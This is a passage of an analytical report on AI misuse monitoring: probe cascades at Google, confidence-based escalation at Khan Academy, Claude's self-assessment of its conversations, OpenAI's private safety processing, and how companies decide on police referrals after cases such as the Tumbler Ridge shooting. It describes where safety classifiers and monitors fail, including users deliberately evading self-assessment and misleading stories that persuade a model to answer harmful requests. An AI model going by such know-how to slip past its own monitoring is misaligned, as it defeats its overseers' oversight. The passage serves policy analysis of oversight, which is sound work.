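Companies differ in which outputs they send to the second stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI screens content with a fast topic filter and runs a more compute-intensive classifier only on high-harm subjects. For biology, the filter checks only whether the content is about the subject. Its flags are highly non-specific, since students revising for a biology exam will also set it off.

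That does no harm if the company discards the flag after it triggers the second check. But if the company kept such flags on users' records, a biology teacher's record would soon contain thousands.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) tried another rule on hacking-related requests to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade they present in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares a probe's score with two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. It sends only the requests in between to a full language model.

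When the cascade sent about 8% of requests to the language model, it made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. The researchers also report a version that beat the language model at roughly one-fiftieth of its running cost. When they chose the thresholds, they counted false alarms on everyday requests as the worst kind of error. Drawing on these findings, Google has since added probes to the public version of Gemini.

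Sending only the doubtful cases onward is efficient if very high scores are reliable, but that is questionable in case B. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful hacking requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders. A tester's request for a working exploit might score above the upper threshold and never reach the model that could examine it more carefully. Under Anthropic's rule, even the highest probe score leads to a second check.

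The Gemini study tested probes on requests alone, so they couldn't use anything in the answer. Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, where one existing design also raised too many false alarms. This matters as people give AI systems longer tasks, because a programmer who pastes in a whole project gives the probe much more text that it could mistake for an attack.

### When the first score says nothing

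A rule that escalates only low-confidence cases needs a first model whose confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this at Khan Academy, an online education provider. A small model decided from a pupil's conversation with a chatbot whether the pupil had understood a piece of mathematics, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system used the decision of a larger model from the same company. Three experts had also judged each of the 2,100 decisions.

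This worked well with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect decision, Haiku's stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 86% of the time. The Haiku cascade nearly matched the accuracy of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% lower cost.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was wrong on about one decision in ten, but it gave only three different confidence values in the study, and they averaged about 99. Its reported confidence was almost as high when it was wrong as when it was right. None of the thresholds Burleigh tried closed the gap to the larger Gemini model.

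Calibration is separate from whether a model's confidence distinguishes its right decisions from its wrong ones. A model is well calibrated if, say, 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was poorly calibrated because its confidence was too low overall, which could send easy cases to the larger model unnecessarily. Its cascade still showed no detectable loss of accuracy compared with the larger model. A company can correct for scores that are all too low by lowering the threshold, but no threshold can separate right and wrong decisions that get the same score.

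School mathematics is an easier setting than misuse monitoring, since no pupil was trying to fool the first model and a quarter of the decisions were positive. But both faults can also occur in misuse monitoring. If a detector's scores are all too high, it escalates too many harmless outputs, which wastes some computing if software does the next check and invades people's privacy if an employee does. If the detector gives the tester's exploit and a criminal's exploit the same score, no threshold can separate them, and the second check has to rely on other evidence to tell them apart.

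### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also used a check it calls self-assessment. After Claude answers, the system instructs it to assess the safety of the conversation. Business Today reports that the short result can give a reason for the flag, the category of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused. Users don't see the result. Self-assessment covers a large part of Claude's traffic and flags conversations for later investigation, but it blocks nothing by itself.

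Because Claude has already processed the conversation, the self-assessment adds only about ten tokens (pieces of text) and less than 2% to computing costs, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*. When researchers left some kinds of fraud and cyberattack out of the training data, it still found 90% of them. In August it found more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse material or related abuse connected to a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities.

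On Fable 5, self-assessment finds 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Business Today specifies that the 78% is a share of the conversations flagged by a more resource-intensive classifier, so it measures how often self-assessment agrees with that classifier's flags. Any harm the classifier overlooks doesn't count as a miss, and if the classifier wrongly flags penetration testers, self-assessment scores better by flagging them too.

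Self-assessment has the same 1% false-positive rate as the hypothetical detector, so if harm were equally rare, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Staff couldn't sensibly read everything it flagged, so they would need the priority levels, another automated check, or both to choose what to read.

Self-assessment may be a poor way to catch Claude's own mistakes. If a misleading story persuaded the model to answer a harmful request, that story is still in the conversation when the model assesses the exchange. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harm, especially when users deliberately try to evade it. But the model can now also consider its finished answer, which sometimes shows what the request was for.

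### What cleared 1,197 flags at Anthropic

A review of contractors' chats shows how much a check on different evidence can do. Anthropic had run the 133 million chats with its filters for biological weapons switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later looked for misuse by running the model Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people had typed in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

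Anthropic then checked where the transcripts came from. Its own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and found a few conversations that somebody might have put to harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

The flags were non-specific, but information about their source, from a record outside the conversation, explained 95% of them. Another model reading the same text probably could not have done this, because a red-teamer's request for dangerous biology is meant to look like a real one.

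The record was not perfectly reliable, however. Anthropic says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers, for example as a red-teamer. Such a person's chats would have looked like authorised work. Staff read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning in those either. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with misuse in up to about a tenth of the red-teaming transcripts. A company that clears flags by their source should keep reading a sample of what it has cleared, and the sample should be larger than 30 if the possible harm is a biological weapon.

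### OpenAI's checks without human readers

In most cascades, a person reviews whatever remains after the automated checks, but OpenAI has designed a cascade for some business customers in which this doesn't happen. Under these customers' Zero Data Retention arrangement, OpenAI keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers after processing a request. Existing safety checks for them examined each interaction separately, so they could miss misuse that shows only across several. The obvious fix is to store the conversations for a while. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was requiring business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days' retention.

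OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announces an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on systems the customer controls, or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software examines related interactions together. If it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of the suspected activity but can't open the conversation. They can still use the signal to decide on enforcement. The customer gets the full alert and may send OpenAI the relevant content to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

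The promise has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff examine them, because the law requires it to report such material. Under its data rules for developers, OpenAI can also impose "Safety Retention" on a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing beforehand, and staff may then read the content that its classifiers flag. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* points out that the promise covers only eligible business customers and developers, not ordinary ChatGPT users.

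Keeping staff out protects confidentiality, but it also removes the person who might notice that a flag is wrong. A reviewer who sees only a category and "high severity" can't tell that the message in case A is harmless. OpenAI might then restrict an account on evidence that none of its employees has read. The customer can prevent this by sharing the conversation, but then it gives up the confidentiality it chose the arrangement for.

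People may still read the conversation, because the customer can investigate alerts in its own systems. If an employee uses the AI system at work, the reader might be a manager instead of a stranger at OpenAI, which many employees would like less.

### Is a machine's reading an intrusion?

OpenAI's design makes sense only if review by software matters much less than review by an employee. There is a good case that it does. A chatbot has to process every word of a message to answer it, so the user has already let software read the conversation. If another program checks the same text, finds nothing and keeps nothing, no one learns anything about the user. Microsoft's automated review on Azure comes close to this, because it doesn't store the prompts it examines. An employee who read the conversation might recognise a neighbour, gossip or think less of someone for asking about a disease.

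The opposing view is that people object to being watched and judged, and software can do both. A company could never afford to have staff read every conversation, but software can read them all, so monitoring that used to be impossible becomes routine. This could discourage people from writing freely even if no employee ever sees what they write. A block or suspension also harms the user just as much when no person has read anything.

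The disagreement matters a great deal in practice because software reads every user's outputs, including those of the great majority whom no detector flags. In the running example, with a loss of 10,000 and a second check whose errors are unrelated to the detector's, the cascade produces a net gain of about 678,000, or 0.68 for each of the million outputs. The gain would disappear if being read by software did each user that much harm, which is less than 1.4% of the 50 assumed for being read by an employee. The cascade is therefore worth running if the harm is zero but does more harm than good if it is 2% of that of a human reading.

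Neither view seems right for every kind of machine reading, because much depends on what the software keeps and passes on. The US Supreme Court treated a drug-sniffing dog's sniff as no real intrusion because the dog can indicate only whether it smells drugs. A language model can process a whole conversation and report any part of it. If it writes a sentence explaining why it flagged a conversation about someone's marriage, an employee who reads only that sentence may learn the most private part.

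An employee who sees only that a law firm's account has a high-severity flag for child abuse has either learned about one of the firm's cases or formed a false suspicion of the firm. Companies should therefore count labels and stored scores as part of the harm to innocent users, especially when they keep the scores for years, as Anthropic may. It is much more plausible that a check does almost no harm if it deletes the text, returns only "nothing found" and leaves no record.

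## How do AI companies decide when staff read a chat or tell the police?

Automated checks can dismiss many flags, but software can't determine whether someone who describes shooting a classmate means it. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic read such conversations and decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI now reports users to the police far more often than it did in 2025. That June, it banned a user over violent conversations but didn't report her, and eight months later she killed eight people.

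### From flag to referral at OpenAI

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. Its software checks for signs of violence using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and comparisons with known files. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can dismiss it, mark it low priority, send it for closer review or find that the user broke the rules. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, and the user can appeal.

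OpenAI can ban someone for breaking its usage policy without finding that they are likely to hurt anyone. Before telling the police, staff investigate further, rating the overall risk against structured criteria and consulting mental-health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. The risk to others must be "imminent and credible" for OpenAI to tell the police, but the company doesn't say how probable an attack must be to count as credible, or how soon to count as imminent.

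The imminence requirement may come from the law. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that US privacy law lets a provider disclose a user's communications if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The law does not clearly require such reports. Imminence is a poor guide to which attacks the police could stop, because they have more time to stop an attack planned for next month than one planned for tonight.

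### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a user in British Columbia who had described violent scenes with guns over several days. About a dozen employees examined her messages, according to Financial Express, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Some thought she might carry out a real attack and wanted to tell the Canadian police. Others doubted that the messages met the company's standard for reporting a user, which a spokeswoman later described as "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's leaders decided not to report her, but the company banned her account.

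On 10 February 2026 she attacked the secondary school in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She killed eight people, five of them students, and at least 25 others were injured. She died at the scene, apparently by suicide. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

A ban is a weak response to someone who may be planning violence offline, because they may not need the tool and the company can no longer see what they write. In this case, the ban also failed to stop the person from using the tool.

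Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. It might have changed little, because local police had already visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it. But the police records contained the kind of evidence that OpenAI lacked. An officer who saw both the descriptions of shootings and the history of guns in the home would have had stronger grounds for concern than either OpenAI or the police had separately.

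About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for AI that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold (O'Leary, 2026). She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to attack someone without discussing the target, means or timing with ChatGPT, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

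The public test still requires a credible and imminent risk, so the main change is in what OpenAI accepts as evidence of one. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the attack. After the attack, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and to periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated detectors.

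### The lawsuits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in an April letter, writing "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Newsday.

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman that month. On 2 September, thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued. They accused executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). On 21 September the province and the local school board sued to recover public spending on policing, health care and a replacement school. Theirs was the 38th case in the same California court, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026).

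The province's main claim is that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. It relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill a young woman. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and the patient killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens.

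No court has applied that duty to an AI company. A therapist meets a limited number of patients in person, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and its reviewers normally read a conversation only after a flag. But the province alleges that reviewers had identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police. If so, the size of OpenAI's user base matters much less, because its staff had already picked out this user.

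The province also argues that OpenAI publicly committed to detecting and reporting threats and then did so carelessly. If a court accepts this, companies will have a reason to say less about their monitoring. When the province sued, OpenAI had not yet responded to the substance of any of the claims and wanted a British Columbia court to hear them.

### From 30 reports a year to 200 in a quarter

OpenAI's staff were already arguing about the threshold for contacting the police in the summer of 2025. Investigators wanted to refer far more cases than the roughly 15 to 30 a year that the company typically did, according to Mint, which also relays the *Wall Street Journal*. The legal team argued for more privacy because it was concerned about the distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

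At one meeting, OpenAI staff from several departments went through about ten cases to settle the criteria for reporting users. The company had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing one with ChatGPT. He had uploaded a map of his school, photographs of himself with a gun, and pictures of students he wanted to imagine killing. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone.

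Role-play is often harmless, and a reviewer who treated every violent story as a plan would report many innocent novelists. But a real map and a real gun are evidence from outside the story, so OpenAI's decision is hard to defend on the reported facts, even though no attack followed.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That rate is over 800 a year, at least 27 times the earlier figure. A lower threshold probably explains part of the increase. More users, better detection or an actual rise in threats could also have contributed.

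OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But as Rijo points out, it has not said how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them or how many led to arrests or charges. Suppose 40 of 200 reported users would otherwise have attacked someone, and staff wrongly cleared one other dangerous user. Now suppose only two of the 200 were dangerous, and staff wrongly cleared ten other dangerous users. OpenAI would publish the same number of referrals in both cases, although the first record is far better.

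Figures on outcomes would help, but they can mislead. If the police visit someone who then does nothing, the visit may have prevented an attack, or no attack may have been coming. Investigators need further evidence, such as a weapon, a written plan or a confession, to tell which. Similarly, the absence of an attack in Texas does not show that the risk was low.

Some reports lead to convictions. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had written to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation.

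A Brazilian case that OpenAI cites in support of its claim is less settled. OpenAI's report reached the Brazilian authorities through the FBI, and they arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had introduced or encouraged an idea. Police need to read messages in context, as OpenAI asks its own reviewers to do.

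OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts for other kinds of disclosure in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports to NCMEC about child abuse material. The NCMEC figure is much larger partly because US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, whether or not anyone is in imminent danger.

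### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic also reported users to the authorities in 2026. On 14 August, someone in San Francisco threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a chat with Claude and claimed to have bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who did not arrest the user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. That month, San Antonio police arrested a man over messages to Claude about a shooting at an elementary school. The FBI had alerted them, but it is unclear whether Anthropic had alerted the FBI.

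The Florida woman wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" her local sheriff's office, and allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's reviewers reported her, and she now faces a felony charge. She has described the chat as a diary.

Her description matters because the Florida law covers threats sent or posted in a way that lets another person view them. Writing in a diary that nobody else can read does not normally threaten anyone, but a company's staff may read a chat, so Anthropic's monitoring may be part of what makes her words a crime. A court will have to decide whether the possibility of staff reading the chat is enough. Users who think of a chatbot as private are taking a legal risk they may not know about.

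The third case shows how a needless visit can happen. On 24 November, a man in South Korea threatened in a chat with Claude to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that Anthropic contacted the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help. The police traced him through his internet address and searched his flat on 2 December, but found no explosives. He told them that Claude's answers had made him angry and that he was "just swearing at it as a joke". They concluded that there was no danger but were still considering charges.

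Anthropic had good reason to take a bomb threat seriously, but a threat in a chat is a non-specific signal, because someone joking in anger can type the same sentence as a bomber. Other evidence can help tell them apart, such as where the person is. The man was on the other side of the Pacific, which made an attack in person less likely, though he had also written about sending explosives. The search came eight days after the chat, too late to stop an attack if one had been imminent.

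Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose information if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. This is broader than OpenAI's stated test because it includes property and does not mention imminence. The policy describes when Anthropic may report a user, but not when it will. Anthropic's report on government requests uses the narrower standard of danger of death or serious physical injury for emergency disclosures. That report leaves out cases where Anthropic reports a user on its own initiative.

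These cases also don't show how sure Anthropic's reviewers must be before they act, or how many similar threats they read and took no action on. The coverage of the South Korean case does not explain whether the company noticed the chat through Claude's self-assessment, another detector or some other way.

In two of the three cases that Anthropic is known to have reported, the threat was against the company or its chief executive. Anthropic may be better able to judge such threats because it knows its own buildings and security. But employees who feel threatened may report a user they would have left alone if the target had been a stranger.

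### Why one missed attack counts for more than many needless visits

After an attack, people can see the harm and ask who could have stopped it. Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the families sued the company. In April, the plaintiffs alleged that the public learned of the flagged account only because employees leaked the story.

A needless police visit rarely attracts much public attention. It harms one household, which may prefer not to tell anyone and may not even know that an AI company made the report. A thousand such visits could do a great deal of harm in total without leading to a single news story or parliamentary hearing. A company that publishes only its number of referrals counts the needless ones as safety work too.

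Hindsight adds to the imbalance, because the warning signs look much clearer to people who read the messages after the shooting. In June 2025, the employees had to compare this user with others who wrote disturbing things, most of whom would probably never attack anyone. To judge the decision fairly, later readers would also need to read the conversations of people who wrote similar things and never attacked anyone.

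Legal risk also gives companies a reason to report more. If the families win, a company that keeps silent about a dangerous user could owe very large damages. A company that reports someone by mistake faces much less legal risk in the United States if it reasonably believed there was an emergency. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers reportedly argued for fewer reports, but lawyers at any AI company now have a strong reason to argue for more.

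Public anger has also pushed against reporting. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI disclosed that a small team could refer threatening conversations to the police, and many users objected, as Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. But people who object to reporting in general can seldom point to a single case as powerful as a school shooting.

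### The "crying wolf" problem

Banks have faced similar pressure for decades. They must tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering, and regulators can fine them if they don't. The economist Előd Takáts modelled the effect of these fines in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank can never be certain whether a transaction is criminal, and the government uses the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. Moderate fines encourage the bank to look for and report suspicious transactions. Very high fines make it report transactions it barely suspects, so each report carries less information and investigators find it harder to pick out the criminals.

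A simplified version with invented numbers applies the idea to chats. Suppose that each referral costs an AI company 1,000 in staff time and lost goodwill, and that the company pays a penalty if a user it did not report attacks someone. It saves money by reporting a user whenever the chance of an attack is above:

cost of a referral / penalty for silence

If the penalty is 100,000, the company reports users with more than a 1% chance of attacking someone, and raising the penalty to 10 million lowers that threshold to 0.01%. In the running example of a million outputs, even the weaker flags had a 0.1% chance of being right, so at the higher penalty the company would send every flag to the police. The police would then learn from a referral only that a detector had flagged something. The company would also have little reason to pay reviewers, because it would report the user whatever they found.

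Takáts found that US experience fitted his model. As fines rose, banks filed more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other changes in law enforcement could also explain that fall. He recommended lower fines and a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing weak ones.

AI companies are comparable in the most important respects. The company has uncertain evidence, the police have limited time, and the penalty for not reporting may soon be much greater than the penalty for a needless report. Platforms' tips about child abuse material have reportedly already overwhelmed German police staff.

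OpenAI's position also differs from that of US banks, which file millions of reports a year under a clear legal duty. OpenAI made a few hundred in a quarter, and no court has yet held that it must make any. Customers rarely learn that their bank has reported them, but news of police visits can drive chatbot users away, so AI companies already have a reason not to report too much. At 200 a quarter across several countries, OpenAI's referrals are probably not overwhelming the police. Police could receive too many weak reports to pick out the serious ones if courts impose very large damages or if every AI company starts reporting each chat flagged for violence.

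Penalties can also discourage companies from reviewing chats. De Mello Barreto warns that if companies must report only the problems they discover, some may choose not to look. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge rely heavily on OpenAI's staff having read the messages. A company that never examined its users' conversations would be harder to accuse of ignoring a known threat, although plaintiffs could still argue that it should have looked. De Mello Barreto also discusses models that run on the user's own device, which would leave the company without access to the conversations.

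### A lower threshold or a higher one?

The main argument for a lower threshold is the scale of the harm. Suppose a mass shooting causes a loss of 100 million and a report to the police prevents one in five such attacks. Suppose also that a needless visit does 10,000 in harm to the user and their family, and takes up 2,000 of staff and police time. By the earlier break-even formula, reporting is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 12,000 / 20,010,000, or about 1 in 1,700. A standard that requires a clear plan with a target and a date would miss many users above that level.

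The police may also know things that a company does not, as they did about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A company that waits until the conversation alone is convincing loses the chance to combine it with what the police know. And someone planning a murder has little reason to discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot.

One argument for a higher threshold is that armed officers visiting a user may frighten or injure someone who was only angry, ill or writing fiction. If one visit in 1,000 led to the user's death, and that death were counted as a loss of 10 million, the average harm of a needless visit would double and the break-even chance would rise to about 1 in 900. A low threshold could also make it easier for someone with access to another person's account to send the police to that person's home.

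The number of reports matters more in this calculation. If police received so many that they prevented one attack in 50 instead of one in five, the break-even chance would rise about tenfold, to 1 in 168. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* describes a YouTube representative's evidence to Britain's Southport Inquiry, which is examining a 2024 attack on children. The representative said the police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes. That is a good argument against reporting every violation, but hate speech is much more common than plans for a shooting, so it is a weak argument against reporting more users like the teenager in Texas.

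A lower threshold could also discourage people with violent thoughts from confiding in a chatbot. The company would then lose the chance to notice the few who are dangerous, so some attacks could become harder to detect.

OpenAI's threshold for reporting in 2025 looks too high for cases in which reviewers had read the conversation and thought an attack was possible. Evidence of means, such as a gun or a map of a school, makes the case for a report much stronger. The case is weaker for an angry outburst with no sign of means, because an attack may be very unlikely and a report would most likely just frighten a household. But these are judgements about types of case, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 200 referrals a quarter is too many or too few.

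Some cases may need a step between a ban and a police report. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, OpenAI is starting to automatically end some violent conversations and temporarily suspend accounts if the conversations recur, and it may notify parents when it suspends a teenager's account over violence. A parent can check whether a child has access to a gun without involving the police, but notifying the parent fails if the parent is careless or is the person the child fears.

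Who makes the decision may matter as much as the written test. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told the Southport Inquiry that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. Lawyers know when the law allows a disclosure, but they also have to protect the company, and the lawsuits have changed what that requires. A written record of the reviewers' estimate of the danger would let an auditor see whether the company reported a user because of that danger or because it might have to pay damages.

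Companies could also make police less likely to dismiss serious reports after false alarms by telling them how strong each report is. Investigators waste the most time when serious and doubtful reports look alike. A referral could state how likely the reviewers think an attack is, include both sides of the conversation, and mention facts that make an attack less likely, such as the user being on a different continent from the office they threatened.

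## Who should look for the legitimate explanation, the system or the user?

A reviewer who notices that a user is an ocean away from the office they threatened has a reason to doubt the flag. A company could have its staff and software look for such reasons before every intrusive step, or it could act on the flag and leave the user to object. Either way, it has to decide who must raise the legitimate explanation, and who loses if nobody can tell whether that explanation is true.

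### The two burdens

The burden of raising, which lawyers call the burden of production, is the duty to put an explanation forward. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the matter is still in doubt once all the evidence is in.

In a self-defence case, the defendant can bear the burden of raising the claim while the prosecution bears the burden of persuasion. In *State v. Messenger* (2022), the Supreme Court of Ohio considered the conviction of Kandle Messenger, who had shot his stepbrother 14 times and said he had feared for his life. Until March 2019, a defendant in Ohio had to prove that self-defence was more likely than not. Since then, a defendant has needed only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the claim, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Messenger testified that his stepbrother had beaten him and threatened to kill him earlier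 that evening, and a woman in the house heard him beg his stepbrother to come no closer. Messenger met his burden, since the trial judge let the jury consider self-defence, but the jury found that the prosecution had disproved the claim and convicted him.

The court added that the burden of raising is not heavy, and that the prosecution's own evidence might even satisfy it. Judges in New South Wales may have to put self-defence to the jury even if the accused chose for tactical reasons not to raise it, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *self defence*, a chapter of guidance for judges. Case A is similar because the user's request for base64 is already in the conversation, so the company shouldn't need the user to point to it.

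The law requires the accused to prove some other excuses. Under the section of the Ohio Revised Code headed *Burden of proof*, the accused bears both burdens for most defences other than self-defence. These include any excuse "peculiarly within the knowledge of the accused" for which it is fair to demand supporting evidence. Under English law, prosecutors must rebut self-defence to the criminal standard, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*. But a person caught carrying a blade in public must prove a good reason or lawful authority for having it, as Police Professional's *Reversing the burden of proof* explains. The tester in case B is much like a chef carrying knives home from work, who knows why they have them when a police officer doesn't.

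A company can also split the burdens. It could expect the tester to mention the contract, but give them the benefit of the doubt if the contract is hard to verify. Or it could search for an explanation itself and cut off everyone for whom it finds none. The second policy would be worse for the tester, even though it sounds more protective.

### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply?

Economists have treated the burden of raising as a way to save money. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) models a lawsuit in which both sides know what the evidence shows and either could present it. If the plaintiff bears the burden, she presents the evidence only when it supports her, and the defendant never has to present any. If the defendant bears it, the reverse happens. The expected cost of each rule is therefore what the side with the burden would spend to present the evidence,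 multiplied by the chance that this side is right.

With the company as plaintiff and the user as defendant, the company should bear the burden if:

P(harmful) × company's cost of showing harm < P(harmless) × user's cost of showing a legitimate explanation

In the running example, 90 of the 10,089 flagged outputs are harmful and 9,999 are harmless. The company should therefore look for the legitimate explanation unless its costs are more than 111 times the user's.

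In Hay and Spier's example, 90% of people obey the law and the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. The plaintiff should then bear the burden unless the initial signal is at least six times as likely after wrongdoing as after lawful conduct. The invented detector's flags are 90 times as likely on harmful outputs as on harmless ones. With the same difference in costs, they would have to be more than 6,000 times as likely to shift the burden to the user, because only 1 output in 10,000 is harmful.

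The model doesn't fit either case perfectly. In case B, the company can't show that the tester has no contract, however much it spends. In case A, the company doesn't know what the conversation contains until it checks, so it can't save money by checking only the flags where the answer will help it.

Hay and Spier also considered a court that gathers the evidence itself, which is closer to a company that checks every flag. They thought this would usually cost more than leaving the task to the plaintiff, because the court must investigate every claim while the plaintiff spends money only on good ones. That saving almost disappears when flagged users must explain themselves, because nearly all of them are innocent. Users would have to give 9,999 explanations, compared with 10,089 checks by the company. The choice then depends on which takes less effort per case. A short software check is a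 much smaller burden than ten minutes of a user's time, so the company should look for the explanation in case A, but in case B its check would find nothing.

Besides cost, the burden of proof can affect how people behave before a dispute arises. Hay and Spier found no such effect under their assumptions. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, concluded that when a dispute is about one side's conduct, that side has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other side bears the burden. A dispute over a flag is about what the user did, so this reasoning also favours putting the burden on the company.

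### How sure must the company be?

Once someone has raised an explanation, the company needs to know how much doubt it can tolerate. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong the evidence must be before a court imposes a penalty, and leaves aside who must produce it. He criticises the usual standard in civil cases, "more likely than not", for ignoring what the penalty achieves. He says it would be absurd to decide on surgery by asking only whether the patient is more than 50% likely to be ill, without considering how much the operation would help a sick patient and how much it would hurt a healthy one.

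In Kaplow's analysis of penalties, requiring less proof deters more harmful acts but also discourages more lawful ones, because innocent people become more likely to be punished by mistake. Only people who were close to undecided change their behaviour. In one of his examples, the expected penalty for a harmful act rises from 100 to 110, which deters only people who value the act at between 100 and 110. If the act does 300 of harm, society gains between 190 and 200 for each person deterred, which is the harm avoided minus the act's value to that person. When someone gives up a lawful act, society loses the act's full value.

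A company deciding how readily to ban people for exploit code should therefore ask who would change their behaviour. A criminal with a supply of new accounts loses little from a ban, but a tester who relies on one account for work may stop using the system for anything that looks dangerous. Suppose that demanding less proof before a ban deters 5 attackers, at a safety gain of 10,000 each, and drives away 200 testers, who lose 500 each. The total safety gain is 50,000 and the testers' total loss is 100,000, so the change would have to deter more than ten attackers to be justified.

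The calculation is different when the company is deciding whether to supply the exploit. A refusal prevents that use directly, even if it deters no one. Kaplow groups such decisions with licences and drug approvals and analyses them separately, because they regulate what people may do next. The decision then depends on how many harmful and harmless requests the company would refuse, and how much harm or benefit each refusal would prevent. If an exploit could do enormous damage, the company may reasonably make the tester prove authorisation before supplying it, even though most people who ask are honest. A tester's failure to prove authorisation justifies withholding the exploit, but the company should have to prove misuse before closing the account or calling the police.

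Kaplow also warns that stricter proof can increase the number of mistaken penalties. Suppose 1,000 testers use a system and the company wrongly restricts 5% of them, or 50 people. It then demands stronger evidence, and the rate falls to 3%. The lower rate reassures another 1,000 testers enough to join, so the company now wrongly restricts 60 people, even though each tester is less likely to be wrongly restricted and twice as many are doing useful work. A company should therefore report both the number and the share of lawful users it restricts by mistake.

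### Five tests for the burden of raising

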